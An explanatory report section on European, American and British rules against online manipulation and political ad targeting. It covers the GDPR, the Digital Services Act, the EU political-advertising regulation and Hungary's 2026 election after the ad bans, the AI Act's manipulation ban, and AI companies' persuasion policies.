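Researchers also disagree about why manipulation is bad. Susser and colleagues think its deepest harm is to autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to their article, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before they conclude that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

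### What European law restricts

Four EU laws bear on different links in the chain from data to action:

| Law | Applies since | Link | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Data | Collecting personal data and drawing inferences from it |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | August 2023 for the first very large platforms, February 2024 for others | Exposure | Some profiling for adverts, and risky feed designs |
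| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Belief and action | AI that manipulates people and causes significant harm |
| Regulation 2024/900 | October 2025 | Exposure | Targeting and delivery of political adverts |

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, which include data about health and political opinions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that reveal such facts indirectly can also be sensitive, so a prediction that Lena is depressed would probably qualify. It is harder to say how the rule applies to the list of 72 numbers with which Meta represents each user, because the numbers together might predict depression even if no single one represents it.

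Companies and regulators have spent years arguing over what counts as consent. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million because Meta had no valid legal basis for its personalised adverts. Later that year, Meta told Europeans to consent to personalised adverts or pay for a subscription. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, for not offering people a version of its service that used less of their data.

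The DSA is stricter about adverts. Platforms may not use profiles based on sensitive data to choose who sees an advert, even with the user's consent. They also may not show profile-based adverts to users they are reasonably certain are under 18. The diet advert would be illegal if Lena were 17 and the platform knew it, or if her mood counted as health data.

### Consent for political adverts

The European Union set stricter rules for political adverts in Regulation 2024/900. A campaign or platform may use personal data to target or deliver an online political advert only if it collected the data from the person, the person explicitly consented to the data being used specifically for political advertising, and it does not profile people using sensitive data. It also may not use the data of anyone it knows to be more than a year below voting age.

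A campaign could not meet these conditions by buying a list of voters and uploading it. Many American campaigns relied on data of this kind in 2020 and would have needed another method in Europe. The regulation also covers the platform's own optimisation, so a platform needs the same consent before it predicts who will respond. This avoids a problem that Ali and colleagues had warned about, that limits on campaigns' targeting would leave more of the choice of audience to the delivery system. Parties can still write to their members and newsletter subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to select among them.

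Political adverts must carry a notice saying which groups the campaign targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether AI helped select the audience. In the three months before an election, only EU citizens, foreign residents who can vote in it, and EU organisations not under foreign control may sponsor adverts about it. Journalists and approved researchers can request details, which the seller must normally provide within a month. The regulation also calls for a public archive that keeps every online political advert for seven years after it last ran.

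Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop political advertising in the EU before the regulation applied (Kroeber-Riel, 2024, *An update on political advertising in the European Union*). Meta stopped running such adverts on 6 October 2025, four days before the rules took full effect. It blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" (Meta, 2025, *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU*). Meta said its only alternative was to offer adverts that did not work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that they would comply. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, disputes that Meta faced an "impossible choice", since the company did choose.

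Both explanations may be partly right. Few users might have consented to the use of their data for political advertising, and a delivery system limited to those users' data would have been worth much less to campaigns. But the regulation allows political adverts that use no personal data, such as those placed beside articles on a relevant topic, and Meta and Google decided that selling these was not worthwhile.

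### Hungary after the bans

Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026 was an early test of what happens when online political adverts stop. In the first nine months of 2025, the ruling Fidesz party and its allies had spent €9.2 million on political adverts on Meta's and Google's platforms, 87% of all such spending in the country, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). All other advertisers combined had spent about €1.4 million.

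Most of the adverts disappeared after the bans, but some got through. Advertisers relaunched removed adverts, left out recognisable politicians or disguised their message. In one cartoon, a fox warned animals living beside the river Tisza, which shares its name with the opposition party TISZA, about a property tax. A page named "Not Our War" had a few hundred followers but ran 380 adverts, and some of its AI-generated videos got hundreds of thousands of views.

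Arning reports in *To Ban or not to Ban?* that the pro-government National Resistance Movement spent at least €200,000 on 183 political adverts on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, but often only after many people had seen them, and accounts that repeatedly broke the rules often kept their access to the advertising system. The €200,000 is about 2% of what Fidesz's side had spent in the first nine months of 2025. The ban probably removed most paid political advertising, but this figure is a minimum for one group and doesn't show how much remained in total.

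Fidesz also tried to replace the lost reach. About 60,000 supporters joined a Facebook group called Fight Club, where politicians and influencers told them which posts to promote. Journalists found around 2,000 fake pages and profiles that liked Fidesz politicians' posts. Candidates posted more often and made more short videos, which Facebook's ranking tends to favour. Political Capital judged that the supporter groups had a modest effect and that paid adverts had reached far more people. TISZA's candidates had fewer followers than Fidesz's but got twice as many reactions.

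TISZA won, but nobody can say how much the bans contributed. Political adverts usually have small effects on votes, so the bans may have contributed very little. Many of Fidesz's voters would have supported it anyway, so its 36% of the vote doesn't show that its campaign worked, although Political Capital treats it as a sign that it did. UTS reports that journalists at the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz considered the bans beneficial on balance because they disrupted the ruling party's propaganda.

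In this case the incumbent lost the most from the ban because it had bought most of the adverts. A common objection to advertising bans is that they help incumbents, who are already well known and often get more news coverage. A ban's effect on competition therefore depends on who was advertising and who can attract attention without paying. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) found that centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of political spending on Meta in eight of the ten EU countries it examined. Larger parties might therefore lose more from a ban. But politicians who are willing to provoke people may gain, according to the article. A far-right page that posted racist AI-generated images got more engagement than any other political Facebook page in the Netherlands, until journalists revealed that two members of parliament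 ran it.

### What the bans cost

The bans also stopped some useful campaigning. Before them, a candidate for mayor could pay to reach only the people in her town. Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* gives the example of unpaid posts by politicians in Paris appearing to voters in Perpignan. It also predicts that millions of people will see appeals to vote a week after the election. Meta's ban also hurts charities, because it covers adverts about social issues.

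The bans also go well beyond the microtargeting that worried lawmakers. In AlgoSoc's analysis of more than 113 elections around the world, adverts with three or more targeting criteria made up only 7% of spending in the median election. Most adverts used a single criterion, usually location. Parties for pensioners or animal rights have used targeting to find the small groups who might support them.

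Researchers also lost data when Google deleted seven years of records on political adverts in the EU. According to Liberties, the civil liberties group for which Arning writes, adverts that Meta fails to recognise as political do not trigger disclosure of their cost or targeting. Illegal campaigns can therefore be harder to study than legal ones were, because a company that officially carries no political adverts has nothing to put in its political archive.

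The new European archive could fix much of this, but it was not ready when the adverts stopped. The Commission had until 10 April 2026 to adopt the technical rules. After Hungary's election that month, Arning was still urging it to build the archive quickly. Voluntary reporting has not supplied the missing information. Of 65 campaigns that AlgoSoc tracked on an industry website during the 2025 Dutch election, only 43 said which media they had used. The centrist party D66, which spent €2.4 million, did not.

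### Do labels and warnings help?

Disclosure is popular with lawmakers because it leaves people free to speak. It should also reduce manipulation if manipulation depends on secrecy. But in three studies with a total of 1,767 participants, Carrella and colleagues found that a popup warning made no meaningful difference to how persuasive people found adverts matched to their personality, which remained more persuasive than the other adverts.

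This result is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because the influence seemed to work just as well when the popup partly revealed it. Perhaps the warning was too general to help, since people can know that an advert suits their personality without knowing which of their weaknesses it exploits. Or perhaps people liked the matched adverts better and saw no reason to resist. In either case, disclosure could make an advert more honest without making it less effective. However, the studies measured ratings of the adverts, and a warning might still affect what people do later.

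Telling people who is behind a message may help more than telling them that it is personalised. *Microtargeting and voters' unawareness* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer) tested both kinds of disclosure rule in a laboratory game. A sender knows a fact that determines which of two parties is better for each of three voters. Two voters always have the same interests, and the third has the opposite ones. The sender shares the majority's interests two-thirds of the time and the minority's otherwise. A voter earns 90 points for choosing the right party, 27 for choosing the wrong one and 60 for abstaining.

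Suppose a ban on microtargeting forces the sender to give everyone the same message, but voters don't know whose side the sender is on. In theory, a majority sender tells the truth, a minority sender lies, and voters believe both, because believing earns them an average of

⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 27 = 69 points,

which beats 60 for abstaining. If the sender must also reveal its interests, voters can believe majority senders and ignore the rest, and their average rises to

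⅔ × 90 + ⅓ × 60 = 80 points.

In the experiment, which had 432 participants, disclosure improved the group's decisions with or without a ban on microtargeting, but only the two rules together limited the sender's ability to steer the result. A ban without disclosure made the group's decisions worse, though van Gils and colleagues count a decision as good when the winning party suits the majority. In their theory, the ban does harm by giving the minority voter better information, which that voter then uses against the majority's interests, and few people would call that a failure of democracy.

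The game also assumes that voters notice and understand the disclosure, which they often don't on real platforms. Dobber and colleagues (2021), cited by van Gils and colleagues, found that many people did not notice labels on online political adverts and that the labels had modest effects on those who did. Labels may be more useful to journalists, rivals and regulators, who look for them and can tell others what they find.

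### Feeds and access to data

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services whose monthly users make up at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. These services must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, keep a public archive of all the adverts they show, and give approved researchers access to data. They must also assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections.

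An optional unprofiled feed does little for people who don't choose it, and switching off X's algorithm did not detectably change existing users' opinions. The option is valuable in itself because it gives people more control, but it is weak protection against political influence. An unprofiled default would reach many more people. It might also protect new users before an algorithm has shaped whom they follow, but no experiment has tested this.

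The duty to reduce risks could have larger effects, because it can force a platform to change the feed for everyone. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its "For You" feed would repeatedly show people videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The announcement followed preliminary findings in February about TikTok's addictive design and in July about its protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

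The case is similar to Lena's, but with videos instead of an advert. When there are signs that someone is unhappy, the feed shows them more of what holds their attention. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone at TikTok intended this. TikTok can still contest the findings, but if the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission has also preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act over scam adverts that people in the EU had seen billions of times (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). Some used AI-generated images of public figures who had supposedly made money from an investment. The Commission says that Meta had identified the problem in its first four annual risk reports, but that it remained largely unchanged.

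Only one of these investigations has clearly led to a penalty that concerns research. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advert archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for transparency and data access and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026). The deadline therefore falls in January 2027, more than three years after the rules began to apply to X.

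Researchers need the data access provided by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) because companies have closed older routes. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta shut its research tool CrowdTangle the next year. The DSA can replace some of what they lost. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data, which could let them measure directly how far a platform's delivery system skews an advert's audience. But *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which the social scientist Katrin Weller described the access as helpful but imperfect, and the law's overall benefits as still somewhat unclear.

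In August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large services (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It classed the chatbot as a search engine because the DSA has no category for AI assistants. The duties that come with listing begin four months after a company is notified, so OpenAI will soon have to assess ChatGPT's risks to elections and give approved researchers access to it. Those researchers could then study persuasion in ordinary conversations, where there is the least evidence.

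### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

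The law covers systems that distort behaviour, even if that was not their objective. It may therefore cover a delivery model that learns by itself to exploit unhappy people, though lawyers could argue over whether such a model uses a "purposefully" manipulative technique. The diet advert might still be legal, because low mood is not on the law's list of vulnerabilities and buying an overpriced diet plan may not be a significant harm. The law is more likely to prohibit an advert that uses the same timing to sell a ruinous loan.

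A regulator would also struggle to prove that the advert caused Lena's decision. Even showing an average effect would require a randomised experiment, and the platform controls the experiments and holds the results. Commission guidelines from February 2025 exclude lawful persuasion from the ban, so it is unlikely to apply to an AI that persuades people openly with accurate arguments.

### The United States and Britain

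A US law that copied the European rules would probably be struck down in court. Vermont once barred drug companies from using a doctor's prescribing records to market drugs to that doctor without the doctor's consent. Sales representatives had used the records to tailor their pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down the law as a restriction on speech. Political speech has stronger protection than marketing, so a law like Regulation 2024/900 would be even harder to defend.

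Free-speech protection also makes feeds difficult to regulate. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It left open whether feeds that respond only to how users behave are also protected. If courts decide they are not, a law against maximising engagement might survive.

States have therefore concentrated on disclosure and deception. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to influence a vote or a purchase while misleading people about its artificial identity. More than two dozen states have passed laws on AI-generated deepfakes in elections, and many of these laws require a label. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on deceptive election content, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for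 users' posts and the other because it violated the First Amendment.

Rogelberg reported that more than 70% of the AI-made adverts in one sample from the 2026 midterms did not disclose their use of AI, so most viewers of these adverts could not rely on a label. The figure doesn't show how many advertisers broke the law, because the rules differ between states and exempt some uses.

The European bans had an early parallel in Washington State, which requires companies that sell political adverts to tell anyone who asks who paid for them and how many people they reached. Google and Facebook responded in 2018 by refusing adverts for the state's own elections. As in Hungary, some political adverts still ran despite a company's ban. Facebook continued to carry them, and in 2022 a judge fined its owner, Meta, $24.7 million for failing to provide the required records.

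Platforms' own rules are sometimes stricter than American law. In the United States and five other countries, Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* bans adverts that discourage people from voting or declare victory too early. The First Amendment limits the government, so Meta can set or drop such rules.

Britain has long banned paid political adverts on television and radio, but allows them online. Since November 2023, digital campaign material has had to carry the name of whoever is responsible for it, including unpaid posts by parties and candidates. The rule therefore covers the same kind of campaigning that European parties turned to after the advertising bans, at least when parties post under their own names.

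British researchers have no right to data like the one in the DSA. A 2025 law lets ministers create one, but Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, warns of a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and the data available. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, reports that the three companies have challenged even the regulator's demands for information under that act, and that X called them "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator.

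### AI companies' rules on persuasion

AI companies limit persuasion through safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company tests for before it releases a model, and usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with it. The leading companies' approaches diverged in 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four categories of risk to track, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse. The policies it published that October still prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes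 situations, causing severe harm.

In August 2025 Anthropic ended its general ban on using Claude for campaign and lobbying material, but kept the ban on deceptive uses and on targeting voters. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude with a fuller rule against manipulation. Under it, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reason, and should treat influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is close to the test Susser and colleagues propose.

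European rules limit companies' freedom to stop assessing manipulation risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed, OpenAI a few months after it had removed this risk from its own framework.

When OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said it would keep them away from conversations about politics, health and mental health. This rule addresses Lena's situation more directly than most laws do. If she tells ChatGPT that she hates how she looks, a diet advert should not appear beside the answer. But the rule depends on software recognising a conversation's topic, and someone may reveal their mood while asking for a recipe. An outside auditor could test the rule by running scripted conversations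 with and without signs of distress and comparing the adverts that appear.

Usage policies work only if companies can detect violations. The commercial models in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* argued for one side of hundreds of political issues because researchers told them to. Those experiments were legitimate, but a campaign could give the same instructions. A request for arguments about taxes looks much the same whether it comes from a student or a party. If a company does catch a customer breaking its rules, the customer can switch to an open model, which the company doesn't control.
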